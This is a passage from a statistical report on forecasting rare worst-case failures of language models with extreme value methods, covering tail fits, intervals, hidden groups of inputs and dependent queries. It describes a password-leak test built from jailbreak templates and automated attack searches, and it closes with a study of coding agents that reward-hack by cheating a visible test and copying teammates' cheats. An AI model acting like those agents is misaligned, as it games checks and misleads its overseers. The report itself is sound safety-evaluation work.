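| 0 | 10.8σ | 9.5σ to 14.5σ | 1 |
| 0.2 | 38.5σ | 28.5σ to 86σ | 160 |

A confidence interval for Q(n) covers the differences between the rows. A prediction interval for the worst query must also cover the spread within each row, which for an exponential tail is about 5σ at every deployment size. More testing does not reduce that spread.

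Schwarzer and Niekum prove that the Gumbel-tail method has an error of this kind even when the tail is exactly exponential. The error comes from random variation in both the evaluation scores and the deployment maximum. With ten fitted scores, the forecast is also biased upward. The method treats the highest of m scores as if it were at the one-in-(m + 1) level, but for exponential scores the average maximum is about 0.58σ higher, so the forecast rises too steeply with n. A different formula for the survival probabilities can remove the bias but not the variance. In one experiment, they fitted the line to 50 scores instead of ten, because with fewer scores even a perfectly straight tail leaves a large forecast error.

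### Four ways to build an interval

The **delta method** treats the forecast as a linear function of the estimated parameters and combines their standard errors. At ξ = 0, the maximum-likelihood estimates of σ and ξ have variances of 2σ²/k and 1/k and a covariance of −σ/k. Writing L for log(nζ), the forecast changes by L for each unit of σ and by σL²/2 for each unit of ξ. Its variance is therefore

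(σ²L²/k) · [1 + (L/2 − 1)²]

plus a negligible term for ζ. With L = 10.8 and k = 100, the standard error is 4.9σ and the 95% interval runs from 1.2σ to 20.4σ.

Both ends of the interval are too low. About 29 of the 100 exceedances should lie more than 1.2σ above the threshold, so the lower end, 1.2σ, cannot be the level that only one query in a million exceeds. The upper end is only about half of the 38.5σ that ξ = 0.2 would give. The lower ends also fall from 3.4σ for the one-in-10,000 level to 2.8σ for one in 100,000 and 1.2σ for one in a million, although rarer levels must be higher. *Inference for extreme values under threshold-based stopping rules* (2019) warns of this inconsistency and uses profile likelihood instead.

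**Profile likelihood** makes the forecast, Q, a parameter of the model. The developer replaces σ in the likelihood with ξ(Q − u)/[(nζ)^ξ − 1], tries many values of Q, and finds the ξ that maximizes the likelihood for each. The 95% interval contains every Q whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum. If the 100 excesses lie at evenly spaced quantiles of an exponential distribution, this interval runs from about 6σ to 40σ. The observed scores limit how low Q can be much more than how high it can be.

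*Automated, Efficient, and Practical Extreme Value Analysis with Environmental Applications* (2016) finds this asymmetry especially useful at high quantiles. According to *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025), of the common methods, profile likelihood usually gives the most cautious upper endpoint. However, the likelihood can be so flat on the right that software has trouble finding that endpoint.

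The **bootstrap** treats the evaluation set as the whole population. The developer draws 2,000 scores from it with replacement, repeats the fit and records the forecast. After 1,000 repeats, the middle 95% of the forecasts form the interval. Murphy and colleagues also chose the threshold again in each resample, which makes the interval include uncertainty about the threshold.

The bootstrap fails for the maximum itself. No resample can contain a score above the highest one observed, and about 63% of resamples have exactly that score as their maximum. For tail fits based on many exceedances, the validity of the ordinary bootstrap was an open question until *Consistency of full-sample bootstrap for estimating high-quantile, tail probability, and tail index* (Litvinova and Silvapulle, 2020) proved that it works. The proof requires that the number of exceedances k grow while their share of the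 sample shrinks, and that the bias become negligible.

Their proof also holds only for limited extrapolation. For a high quantile, the logarithm of the extrapolation ratio must be small compared with √k; in the example above, these are 6.2 and 10. For the probability of exceeding a fixed level when ξ = 0, L²/2 must be small compared with √k, but here it is 59. The theorem therefore offers little support for a bootstrap interval this far out. Drawing smaller resamples is valid more generally, but Litvinova and Silvapulle note that it doesn't appear to work well in samples of realistic size.

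**Bayesian fitting** starts from a prior distribution for σ and ξ and updates it with the likelihood. Each draw from the posterior distribution gives a forecast, and the middle 95% of these forecasts form an interval. To get a prediction interval, simulate a deployment maximum for each draw and take the middle 95% of the simulated maxima.

Averaging over the draws can also change the main forecast. Suppose the posterior gives weights of 25%, 50% and 25% to ξ = −0.2, 0 and 0.2. The expected number of queries per million beyond 10.8σ is then 0.25 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 160, or about 40, compared with one if the forecast uses only the middle estimate.

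### How often the intervals contain the truth

Litvinova and Silvapulle simulated samples of 200 and 1,000 points from nine distributions. Bootstrap intervals for a tail probability usually came closer to 95% coverage than intervals based on a normal approximation, especially for lighter tails. But the extrapolation ratio was never more than 4, so the results are weak evidence of how either method would perform in forecasts at a ratio of 500.

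The bootstrap did worse in other simulations. *Inference for extreme values under threshold-based stopping rules* reports poor coverage for return levels. In *Bootstrapping Estimators based on the Block Maxima Method* (2024), intervals from small samples had to be enlarged to reach 95% coverage. The correction factors suited the 100-year level, and further simulations showed that other targets, such as the 200-year level, may need different ones. A developer who calibrates an interval at a ratio of 10 therefore can't assume the same correction works at 1,000.

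Threshold choice also affects coverage. *Empirical Likelihood based Confidence Regions for first order parameters* (2010) compares intervals for the shape parameter. One method had satisfactory coverage, but sometimes only over a very narrow range of thresholds. *Applications of threshold models and the weighted bootstrap for Hungarian precipitation data* (2013) combines the bootstrap with profile likelihood. The resulting intervals were usually wider than ordinary profile intervals and performed better on the rainfall records.

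Lam and Mottet (2015) ran the most relevant test of far extrapolation in *Tail Analysis without Parametric Models*. They drew 200 points from a lognormal distribution, fitted a GPD to the points above a threshold (about 24 on average), and calculated 95% delta-method intervals for the probability of several ranges of values. In 100 repetitions, the interval for the range from 4 to 5 contained the true probability 62% of the time. For the range from 9 to 10, where the extrapolation ratio is about 900, coverage was 37%, so a nominal 95% interval can miss the true probability more often than it contains it. The intervals were symmetric and the fits used few points, so better methods and more data should improve coverage.

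### Fixing ξ at zero

If the developer assumes ξ = 0 instead of estimating it, the forecast's standard error in the example falls from 4.9σ to 1.1σ. The 95% interval narrows to between 8.7σ and 12.9σ, even though the same 100 exceedances are still compatible with ξ = 0.2.

By the variance formula, estimating ξ instead of fixing it at zero widens the interval by a factor of √(1 + (L/2 − 1)²), which is 4.5 at a million queries and 7.9 at a billion. Fixing ξ at zero therefore appears to add the most precision where that assumption is hardest to check. *Wind and Wave Extremes over the World Oceans from Very Large Ensembles* (2014) also reports much wider intervals with the GPD than with the exponential in forecast data, and its main article used the exponential estimates.

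A Bayesian compromise is to give ξ a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. This prior carries as much information about ξ as the 100 exceedances do, and it narrows the interval from ±0.2 to about ±0.14. The prior would be reasonable if the developer had fitted many similar models and found values of ξ in that range. Without such a record, the added precision comes from an assumption, not from data.

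Coles points out that the usual measures of uncertainty assume the fitted family is correct, so they should be treated as lower bounds on the real uncertainty. *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis* (Blanchet and Murthy, 2016) starts from this point.

### Bounds that drop the fitted family

Lam and Mottet replace the GPD with a much weaker assumption, that the probability density is convex beyond some point a. The density then falls ever more slowly, as it does in the tails of all common distributions. From the data, they estimate the density at a, its slope there and the share of scores above a. They then search all convex tails that fit these three numbers for the worst case, the one that gives the target range the highest probability. The search is manageable because the worst-case tail consists of at most three straight segments, the last of which may stretch towards infinity.

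The table shows average 95% upper limits in the lognormal test, as probabilities per million.

| Range of values | Extrapolation ratio | True probability | GPD upper limit | Convex-tail bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5 | 2 | 2,140 | 3,870 | 10,300 |
| 6 to 7 | 30 | 120 | 550 | 4,330 |
| 9 to 10 | 900 | 3.5 | 103 | 2,310 |

The convex-tail bounds were at least as high as the true probability in 94% to 100% of repetitions, but on average they were about 5 times too high in the first row and 660 times too high in the last row. Lam and Mottet also priced an insurance contract from 2,156 Danish fire losses, only seven of which were large enough to trigger a payment. Their upper bound on the expected payment was 1.99 million kroner. The GPD interval ran from −0.03 to 0.23 million, although the contract does not allow negative payments. Lam and Mottet recommend the GPD for someone who needs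 only the order of magnitude, and the worst-case bound for someone who needs a reliable guarantee.

Convexity does almost nothing to limit the chance of exceeding a distant level. The density at a and its slope force some of the tail to lie in a triangle next to a, but the rest can be spread arbitrarily far out. For an exponential tail, the triangle holds exactly half of the scores above a. In the example with 2,000 queries, placing a at the threshold gives an upper bound of 2.5% of all queries, or 25,000 per million, at 10.8σ and at every level beyond it. Moving a outward lowers the bound, but the developer still needs scores near a to estimate the density there, so the bound can't fall much below 1/m, about what pass/fail testing achieves.

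Blanchet and Murthy allow the true distribution to differ from the fitted one, as long as the Rényi divergence of order α between them is at most δ. If the fitted probability of exceeding a level is A, the highest probability under any allowed distribution is roughly a constant times A^(1 − 1/α) when α is above 1. With α = 2, this bound falls only like the square root of A. For example, with α = 2 and δ = 0.05, a fitted probability of one in a million becomes a bound of about 230 in a million.

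As α approaches 1, the measure becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the bound becomes much looser. For the same δ, the upper bound on a probability estimated at one in a million rises to about 6,400 in a million. If the reference distribution is Gumbel, the worst-case tail under Kullback–Leibler divergence falls roughly like 1/x, which corresponds to ξ = 1. Blanchet and Murthy consider such bounds too pessimistic for most uses.

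When α is above 1, the worst-case tail has shape αξ/(α − 1), so a fitted ξ of 0.1 becomes 0.2 at α = 2. A fitted ξ of zero stays at zero, which matters for the Gumbel-tail method because it assumes ξ = 0. At the fitted one-in-a-million level, the bound of 230 per million covers the 160 per million that ξ = 0.2 would produce. At the fitted one-in-a-billion level, the bound is about 7 per million, which is too low to cover the 26 per million that ξ = 0.2 would produce.

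For 48 years of rainfall in south-west England, the ordinary estimate of the 100-year daily rainfall was 98.6 ± 17.7 mm, and the robust bound was about 132 mm. A GPD fit to the same site gave 106.3 ± 40.7 mm, so its upper end, 147 mm, was higher than the robust bound. In a second example, Blanchet and Murthy simulated 2,000 points from a heavy-tailed distribution with no values between 5 and 55. For most block sizes, the standard 95% interval for the one-in-1,000 level lay far below the true value. The robust bound stayed above the true value, but Blanchet and Murthy had set α using outside knowledge of how heavy the tail could be.

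### What to report

The interval widens with distance, so a developer should report one for each extrapolation ratio and state which sources of uncertainty it includes. The table shows this widening on the probability scale for the 2,000-query example, with the threshold and scale matched to the earlier Gumbel-tail forecast (u = −2.5 and σ = 0.43 on the ψ scale). It gives the elicitation probability exceeded by one query in n, allowing only for error in ξ.

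| Deployment size n | Extrapolation ratio | ξ = −0.2 | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 4% | 19% | 63% |
| 20,000 | 10 | 9% | 55% | 98% |
| 200,000 | 100 | 14% | 80% | 99.99% |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 17% | 90% | over 99.99% |

Suppose the developer will release the model only if this probability stays below 90%. The middle forecast stays below that limit up to about 1.1 million queries. The upper end of the interval crosses it at about 6,600 queries, an extrapolation ratio of 3.3, while the lower end never rises above 25%. For any deployment larger than about 6,600 queries, the interval therefore includes values that would allow the release and values that would block it.

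The Gumbel-tail method tends to forecast too high, but Schwarzer and Niekum warn against treating this as a safety margin, because the size of the overestimate depends on the tail and on the extrapolation ratio. They suggest adding a deliberate margin to an accurate forecast, or comparing a confidence bound with the limit. Using the confidence bound, the developer in this example could approve a deployment of up to 6,600 queries and would need more evidence for a larger one. Testing 32,000 queries instead of 2,000 would narrow the interval for ξ to about ±0.05. If the other estimates stayed the same, the upper end of the forecast interval would cross 90% at about 120,000 queries, only about four times the size of the evaluation set.

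## Curved tails and hidden groups of inputs

A confidence interval covers random error around a fitted tail, but a forecast can also miss consistently in one direction. Schwarzer and Niekum analyze such misses for the Gumbel-tail method, which extends a straight line through the ten highest test scores. They split the error in forecasting the highest of n deployment scores into three terms:

forecast − actual maximum ≈ rank term + curvature term − occupancy term

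The rank term comes from fitting the line to only a few random scores. The curvature term appears when the true tail bends. The occupancy term appears when deployment includes a hidden group (a rare kind of input with its own score distribution) that is absent from the test set.

The depth of a score x is −log S(x), so the score that one query in n exceeds lies at depth log n. A tenfold increase in rarity adds 2.3 to the depth. The local slope is the rise in score per unit of depth near the highest test score, at depth log m. For an exponential tail, the slope equals the scale σ at every depth.

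### Overestimates on a straight tail

The method's upward bias on an exponential tail, measured in units of the local slope, depends only on the number of fitted scores and the extrapolation ratio. The table gives this bias for ten fitted scores. The last column applies it to the earlier Gumbel-tail example, in which the one-in-1,000 query has an elicitation probability of 10.8% and the local slope is 0.43.

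| Extrapolation ratio | Average overestimate, in local slopes | Deployment size that the average forecast would suit | Average forecast and average maximum in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 | 2.2n | 64%, against 53% |
| 100 | 1.53 | 4.6n | 89%, against 79% |
| 1,000 | 2.26 | 9.6n | 97%, against 92% |

Schwarzer and Niekum confirmed the averages by running the method a million times on simulated exponential scores.

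They separate the causes of the bias for an extrapolation ratio of about 20, where it totals 1.00 local slope. The method places the highest test score about 0.58 too shallow on average, but the i-th highest only about 1/(2i) too shallow. Placing all the scores too shallow lifts the whole line and adds 0.15. Placing the top ones too close together makes the line too steep and adds 0.93. Regressing log survival on the score, rather than the score on log survival, adds 0.50. The method also reads the line at depth log n, while the expected maximum of n scores lies 0.58 deeper, which subtracts 0.58 from the total.

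The formula that removes this bias uses the sums H_j = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/j, with H_0 = 0. The i-th highest test score has an average depth of H_m − H_(i−1). If the developer regresses the scores on these depths and reads the line at H_n, the average error on an exponential tail is zero for any number of fitted scores.

The random error remains, so at a ratio of about 20, the root-mean-square error falls only from 3.2 local slopes to 2.6. No forecast that uses only the ten highest scores, and shifts and scales with them, can reduce this error below about 2.3 local slopes.

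This noise also matters for interpreting the original experiments, in which Jones and colleagues underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases. A forecast that errs equally often in both directions would underestimate it in 50%. An approximate calculation suggests that, on an exactly exponential tail, the method would underestimate the actual maximum about 40% of the time at ratios from 10 to 1,000, so the rank term could account for most of the difference. The 24% rate in the two-choice tests is harder to explain this way and may mean that those tails fell faster than exponentially.

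The rank term pushes the forecast toward overestimation, which *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (2026), an earlier version of Schwarzer and Niekum's paper, calls "the safety-favorable direction". The term adds only about two local slopes at a ratio of 1,000, and a bend in the tail or a hidden group of inputs can easily outweigh that.

### Tails that bend

A straight line overshoots when a tail falls faster than exponentially, because each further unit of depth adds less to the score than the one before, and undershoots when the tail falls more slowly. The table shows both cases for a line through the true one-in-100 and one-in-1,000 scores, which leaves out the rank term. The power law in the table has ξ = 0.2.

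| One query in | Normal, true score | Normal, line | Power law, true score | Power law, line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.72 | 3.85 | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| 100,000 | 4.26 | 4.62 | 10.0 | 6.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.75 | 5.38 | 15.8 | 8.4 |

If scores are normally distributed, only about one query in 27 million exceeds the line's forecast of the one-in-a-million score. If they follow the power law, about one in 42,000 does, so a deployment of a million queries would contain about 24 such queries instead of one.

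Going from 1,000 tests to a million only roughly halves the bend relative to the local slope for normal scores, and more testing never shrinks the relative bend for a power law. A generalized Pareto fit can follow either kind of bend, but it requires estimating ξ.

The rank term raises the forecast in both cases, so it adds to the error for normal scores and partly cancels the error for the power law. A method with partly canceling errors can look accurate at one test size and ratio but fail at another.

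### Five scores on real prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum looked for these effects in the WildChat conversations. They simulated forecasts with 1,000, 5,000 and 25,000 test prompts, each for a deployment ten times as large. They used the four scores introduced earlier and a fifth, the total improbability of all the tokens in the answer. The table gives the average forecast error, measured in local slopes. A positive number means the forecast was too high. A straight tail would give 0.79 in every cell.

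| Score | 1,000 tests | 5,000 tests | 25,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.58 | 1.85 | 0.99 |
| Toxicity | 1.09 | 2.46 | 0.95 |
| Average improbability | 1.71 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Offensive opening word | −2.53 | 0.35 | 3.38 |
| Total improbability | 1.32 | −0.66 | −2.14 |

Only average improbability moved steadily towards the straight-tail value, ending slightly below it. Total improbability is calculated from the same answers, but its forecasts went from too high to much too low, so the shape of the tail depends heavily on how a developer defines the score. The offensive-word forecasts moved in the opposite direction. Part of that rise is an artifact, because the largest simulated deployment drew 250,000 times from only 121,097 prompts and couldn't contain anything riskier than the worst of them. That cap probably accounts for less than one of the 3.38 slopes.

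Schwarzer and Niekum suspect that the scores for length, toxicity and offensive words have a maximum. If the top test scores are not yet close to that maximum, the line continues straight past it. When they ran the same test on uniform scores, which have a hard maximum, the forecasts were about 12 local slopes too high.

The evidence for a ceiling in the real scores is weaker because it depends on first subtracting the bend at the edge of the test data, and the estimate of that bend is unstable. For answer length, the error left after the subtraction was +5.75 slopes when the bend was estimated from a narrow range of scores, and −1.55 when it was estimated from a wide one. This instability makes the explanation for the total error unreliable, although the total itself is reliable.

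Changing the number of fitted scores tests more directly for curvature. With answer length, the average error followed the prediction for a straight tail, crossing zero near 80 fitted scores and reaching −1.5 slopes at 500. With average improbability, it rose from 1.1 slopes at ten scores to 6.7 at 500, because the line was then being fitted to a wide, curved part of the distribution.

### A group that testing misses

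Suppose that a hidden group makes up a fraction ε of all queries. The chance that m random tests include none of its members while n deployment queries include at least one is

(1 − ε)^m · [1 − (1 − ε)^n]

If a group makes up one query in 10,000, there is about a 90% chance (0.9999^1000) that 1,000 tests all miss it. A deployment of a million queries would still contain about 100 queries from the group. The next table varies the size of the group.

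| Group's share of queries | Chance that 1,000 tests miss it | Expected members among a million queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 10 |
| 1 in a million | 99.9% | 1 |

A group whose share of inputs is well below 1/m but well above 1/n will probably be absent from the m test inputs and present in the n deployment inputs. This range widens as n grows relative to m, so extrapolating further leaves more room for such groups.

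Suppose the line through the visible scores predicts an elicitation probability of 6% for the one-in-a-million query, but every query in the one-in-10,000 group has a probability of 50%. The forecast for the worst query is then too low by a factor of about eight, and the group alone produces about 50 failures per million queries.

The developer cannot detect the group by analyzing the test scores if none of the test queries belong to it. A test set of 1,000 queries has about a 90% chance of missing a group that makes up one query in 10,000. When that happens, the scores follow the same distribution as they would if the group did not exist, so they are only weak evidence against it, with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 to 1. A generalized Pareto fit, a bootstrap interval and a goodness-of-fit test use only these scores, so their results would be the same whether or not the group exists. A Bayesian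 analysis can allow for a hidden group, but only if the developer includes that possibility in the prior.

Schwarzer and Niekum prove a related result about the populations that test and deployment queries come from. They take exponential scores with σ = 1, for which the one-in-a-million score is 13.8. Adding 23.8 to the scores of two deployment queries per million raises the one-in-a-million score in deployment to at least 23.8, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two populations stays below 0.00004. A developer who finds that test and deployment queries look almost identical on average may therefore still know little about the worst deployment queries.

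Forecasts from equally good test sets can also disagree widely when each set is just large enough to include a few members of the hidden group. One member among the top ten scores pulls the line steeply upwards, two or three pull it differently, and none leaves it unchanged. The forecasts become stable once the group fills the top ten, when the line describes the group's own tail.

### Experiments with a known rare group

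Schwarzer and Niekum built two test environments in which they controlled the rare group. The first is the password game described earlier. For each of 40 passwords, they generated 1,864 prompts from four families of jailbreak templates. They then added six much stronger prompts for each password, which they found with an automated search for token strings that make the model reveal the password. The strong prompts made up 0.32% of the total, so a test set of 44 prompts contained none of them about 87% of the time, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained some.

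For the 600-million-parameter model Qwen3-0.6B, the forecast probabilities had a root-mean-square error of a factor of about 57. In a harsher version, the test set contained only the mildest family of prompts, and the deployment set contained only the other families. The forecasts were too low in 67 of 70 cases, and the typical error grew to a factor of about 5,000.

The second environment is a gridworld, a small simulated board on which a trained agent has ten steps to reach a goal. The score is the agent's regret, the gap between its expected reward and the best achievable. Most boards had no traps, but 0.15% had many. About 86% of test sets of 96 boards contained none of these trap boards, while a deployment set of 1,920 contained about three on average. In those cases, the forecast described the agent's regret only on boards without traps.

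Both environments were designed to make the forecast fail, so they demonstrate the mechanism but can't be used to estimate how often real deployments contain such groups. The underestimates for all eleven models on toxic WildChat prompts are more natural evidence, although a slowly falling tail could also have caused them.

In a first test on the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B, the typical error was smaller, a factor of 12, but this model leaked the password easily. Between 2.7% and 4.2% of the deployment prompts had a leak probability above 10%, so a test set of 44 prompts contained one or two of them on average, and the dangerous inputs were no longer hidden.

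Schwarzer and Niekum then wrote stricter instructions for the model and searched for new attacks. Once failures were rare again, the forecasts missed by about four to six orders of magnitude on average for models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The small error in the first test was therefore not evidence that larger models are easier to forecast.

The stricter version also shows that test scores can add little to a forecast. For three of the four model sizes, a developer who ignored the scores and always predicted a worst-case leak probability of 100% would have been off by a typical factor of between 1.2 and 6. The first round of automated attacks had failed to break the fourth model's instructions, and for that model the same guess would have been off by 14 orders of magnitude. An accurate forecast required knowing whether a successful attack existed, and the ordinary prompts did not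 reveal that.

Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to fine-tune the model until its tail follows the line. This cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold in the password game and 14-fold in the gridworld, and also lowered the worst-case risk. An early attempt on toxic WildChat prompts left models answering ordinary prompts mostly with asterisks, but a later version that changes the model as little as possible cut the error 3.2-fold.

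### Floods with more than one cause

Hydrologists have long dealt with the same problem, which they call mixed populations. In the high valleys of California's Sierra Nevada, melting snow causes a moderate flood in most springs. Occasionally, a warm winter storm drops rain on the snowpack and causes a far larger one. On rivers in the eastern United States, ordinary rain produces most yearly peak flows, but hurricanes produce many of the largest.

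A single curve fitted to all yearly flood peaks mostly describes the more common cause, snowmelt. If a rainstorm flood occurs in one year out of 50, a 40-year record has a 45% chance of containing none, and the curve then describes only snowmelt floods. If the record contains both kinds, a plot of flood size against rarity often bends where the rarer cause becomes the main one.

When hydrologists can assign a cause to each flood, they fit a separate distribution to each cause and combine the results. If the causes act independently, the chance that the river exceeds level x in a given year is

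1 − [1 − P_snow(x)] · [1 − P_rain(x)]

If snowmelt exceeds a given level with probability 0.1% and rain exceeds it with probability 2%, the combined probability is 2.1%. Extending the snowmelt curve alone would have given 0.1%.

Hydrologists also have information that a tail fit does not include. They know from weather records that large winter storms occur in the region, even if none has yet hit the valley they are studying. They can use measurements from neighboring rivers, old accounts of floods, and sediment left by floods before records began. The closest equivalents for a language model are test results from other models on the same kinds of input and incident reports from earlier releases.

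### Testing and forecasting by group

The same approach carries over to an evaluation set. The developer divides queries into types, such as by language, topic, length or known style of attack, and estimates each type's share w_g of deployment traffic, perhaps from the logs of an earlier model. After testing each type separately, the developer combines the survival functions:

S(x) = Σ w_g S_g(x)

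This lets the developer test a rare type far more often than it occurs. Suppose a suspected group makes up one query in 10,000 and the developer can run 1,000 tests. A random sample would include any of the group's queries only about 10% of the time. If the developer instead runs 500 tests on the group, those tests outnumber the 100 members expected among a million deployment queries, so the forecast for that group needs no extrapolation. The other 500 tests cover ordinary queries, whose extrapolation ratio rises from 1,000 to 2,000. On the depth scale, that lengthens the extrapolation by only 0.7, from 6.9 to 7.6.

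Pooling the two sets of 500 without weights would treat the group as half of all traffic and overstate its failures 5,000-fold. With the correct weight, an average elicitation probability of 20% in the group adds about 20 expected failures per million queries. If an attack becomes popular after release and the group's share triples, the developer can triple that figure without running new tests. Schwarzer and Niekum caution that deliberately producing many severe failures may be dangerous even during an evaluation, so some groups need to be tested in a contained environment.

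Fitting a separate tail to each group matters most when the tails fall at different rates. Suppose the number of ordinary queries above a given score falls tenfold with every point, while the number in the one-in-10,000 group falls tenfold with every four points. Ordinary queries outnumber the rare group above any threshold lower than about 5.3. Above a score of 10, however, a deployment of a billion queries would contain about 316 queries from the rare group and have only about a 10% chance of containing an ordinary one, so a line fitted to ordinary scores would miss nearly all of the risk.

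On a plot of log survival against the score, the change of source appears as a kink where the steeply falling curve flattens out. The kink is visible only if the test set contains several members of the group. If the group makes up one in 10,000 inputs, a test set needs about 30,000 random inputs for a 95% chance of including at least one member, and about 157,000 for the same chance of including at least ten.

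A single high point is weak evidence of a kink, because even on an exponential tail the highest score lies three or more local slopes above its expected place on the line about 5% of the time. Reading the highest-scoring queries is more informative. If most of them share a feature that is rare in the rest of the test set, the developer can collect more queries with that feature and fit them separately.

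A developer who has complete results from similar past cases can make a forecast more accurate by correcting it for past forecast errors. In the password game, a correction learned from 33 passwords and applied to the other seven cut the typical error from a factor of 57 to about 7. In the version with only mild test prompts, the error fell from a factor of about 5,000 to 12. The correction works when the hidden group adds a similar amount of risk each time, but a developer can't use it to determine which of two deployments with the same visible tail will contain the group.

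Schwarzer and Niekum show that if a developer assumes no high score is more than ρ times as common in deployment as in the population of test queries, the forecast should be made for ρn queries instead of n. With ρ = 10, a forecast for a million queries becomes one for ten million. The assumption fails if deployment includes a group of queries that is absent from the test population and scores higher than everything in it.

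The developer can at least bound the combined share of traffic from groups that nobody has thought of. One estimate of this share is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the number of queries. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. If 20 types appear only once among 1,000 queries, about 2% of future queries will belong to unseen types.

Fixing the list of types and then sorting a fresh random sample gives a firmer bound. If all m queries in the sample fit a listed type, the 3/m rule limits the combined share of all unlisted types to about 3/m, with 95% confidence. In a deployment of a million queries, a sample of 1,000 therefore allows up to about 3,000 unlisted queries, and a sample of a million allows about three. Samples that large are realistic because sorting a query requires only a classifier, whereas measuring its elicitation probability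 can take hundreds of answers.

The bound covers only differences that the classifier can detect. If a particular phrase in a programming question makes the model misbehave, the classifier will label that query as programming, and the count of unlisted types will stay at zero.

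## When deployment queries are not independent

The chance that all n queries score at most u is F(u)^n only if the queries are independent. The forecasts by Angell and colleagues and the Gumbel-tail method both rely on that assumption.

Real traffic violates the independence assumption in several ways. A user who gets a refusal often rephrases the request and tries again in the same session, so one risky query tends to arrive with others. Thousands of people may paste the same prompt template from a forum. Agents that share a codebase can copy one another's mistakes. After a chemical spill, many users may ask about the same substance within hours.

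How long the dependence lasts matters most for the forecast. A run of retries ends within minutes, and extreme value theory can account for such short-range clustering with one extra parameter. A model update is a common cause that affects every later query, and the theory has no correction for it. A news event that causes one busy afternoon is a single cluster in a forecast for the year, but a common cause in a forecast for that afternoon.

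### The extremal index

For many kinds of dependent scores, and a high threshold u,

P(highest of n scores ≤ u) ≈ F(u)^(nθ)

where θ is a number between 0 and 1. Leadbetter (1983), in *Extremes and Local Dependence in Stationary Sequences*, called it the extremal index. With θ = 0.1, the highest of a million scores behaves like the highest of 100,000 independent ones.

If every query arrives twice in a row, the highest of n scores is the highest of n/2 independent ones, so θ is 1/2. *Some variations on the extremal index* (Buriticá, Meyer and colleagues, 2021) describes a sequence in which each score is the largest of three neighboring random numbers. Every very large number then appears in three successive scores, so θ is 1/3. In both cases, 1/θ is the average number of exceedances in a cluster.

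A cluster can also fade gradually. In an example that Leadbetter credits to de Haan, each score is the larger of a new heavy-tailed random value and r times the previous score, where r is less than 1. The extremal index θ is then 1 − r. If a risky conversation lost a tenth of its score with each message, θ would be 0.1 and clusters would contain ten exceedances on average.

Leadbetter's theory assumes that the pattern of dependence stays the same over time. It also needs a mixing condition. When a sufficient gap separates any group of early queries from any group of later ones, whether all the early scores stay below the threshold must be almost independent of whether all the later ones do. The gap may be long, but it must become a negligible share of the deployment as n grows. Scores closer together than the gap may depend on one another in any way.

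If this condition holds and θ is above zero, clustering shifts and rescales the distribution of the highest score but leaves its shape parameter ξ unchanged. The developer can therefore keep the fitted tail and compute the forecast for θn queries instead of n. In the earlier Gumbel-tail example, θ = 0.1 would lower the forecast for the worst of a million queries from 90% to 74%, which was the original forecast for 100,000 queries. Converting elicitation probabilities to elicitation scores doesn't affect θ, because the same queries exceed the threshold on either scale.

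### The chance of a failure and the size of a burst

Suppose each query has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the failure threshold, and the deployment has a million queries. If the queries are independent, the chance of at least one failure is about 1 − e^(−1), or 63%. If they are dependent with an extremal index of θ = 0.1, the chance is about 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%.

The expected number of failures is one in both cases, because expected values add whether or not the queries are independent. When failures occur, there are therefore 1.6 on average under independence and 10.5 with clustering. If every cluster contains exactly ten failures, the chance of ten or more is 9.5%, compared with about one in nine million under independence.

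Assuming independence therefore overstates the chance of at least one failure and understates how many failures can occur together. This errs on the side of caution if a single failure would be catastrophic, but it can leave a team that can handle only three incidents a day unprepared for a cluster of failures.

Clustering also makes a log with no failures weaker evidence of a low failure rate. If a million independent queries produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is three per million. With an extremal index of θ = 0.1, the bound is 30 per million, because at a given failure rate, a long run without failures is more likely when failures cluster.

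Leadbetter proves that, over long periods, the clusters arrive almost like independent random events. At an average of one failure per million queries, a deployment of 100 million queries has 100 expected failures, with a standard deviation of 10 if the failures are independent. If they come in clusters of exactly ten, and the clusters arrive independently, the standard deviation rises to about 32.

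### A common cause

Now suppose there is a 1% chance that an update makes the model fail on one query in 10,000, and that otherwise it never fails. The average failure rate is still one per million, but the chance of at least one failure barely depends on the number of queries.

| Queries after the update | Expected failures | Chance of any, independent | Chance of any, θ = 0.1 | Chance of any, common cause |
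|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 9.5% | 1% |
| 10 million | 10 | over 99.99% | 63% | 1% |
| 100 million | 100 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 1% |

In the last column, a larger deployment makes the burst larger, not more likely. If the update is bad, it causes about 100 failures in the first row and 10,000 in the third. No fixed positive θ can reproduce that column, because θ would have to be 0.01 in the first row, 0.001 in the second and 0.0001 in the third. The mixing condition fails because an early failure shows that the update was bad, which makes later failures likely no matter how long the gap.

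More traffic doesn't solve the problem, because a billion queries to one version of the model show the effect of only one update. The developer can fit a separate tail for each version, but has to estimate the chance of a bad update from other evidence, such as the record of past updates. If none of fifty past updates had caused such a failure, the 95% upper bound on that chance would be about 6% per update.

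### Agents that copy one another

The average failure rate stays fixed in the examples above, but copying can raise it. Vaid found this in 17 preregistered experiments (*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, 2026). The agents had to solve programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade any workaround, so the agents could pass that test only by cheating.

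The cheating rate was 7% among agents working alone and 94% among agents that saw a teammate's cheat listed as accepted in a shared record. In an experiment that varied the number of accepted cheats in the record, adding the first raised the rate from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1 and from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna's high starting rate probably comes from a sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted. That sentence by itself led 30 of 68 agents working alone to cheat.

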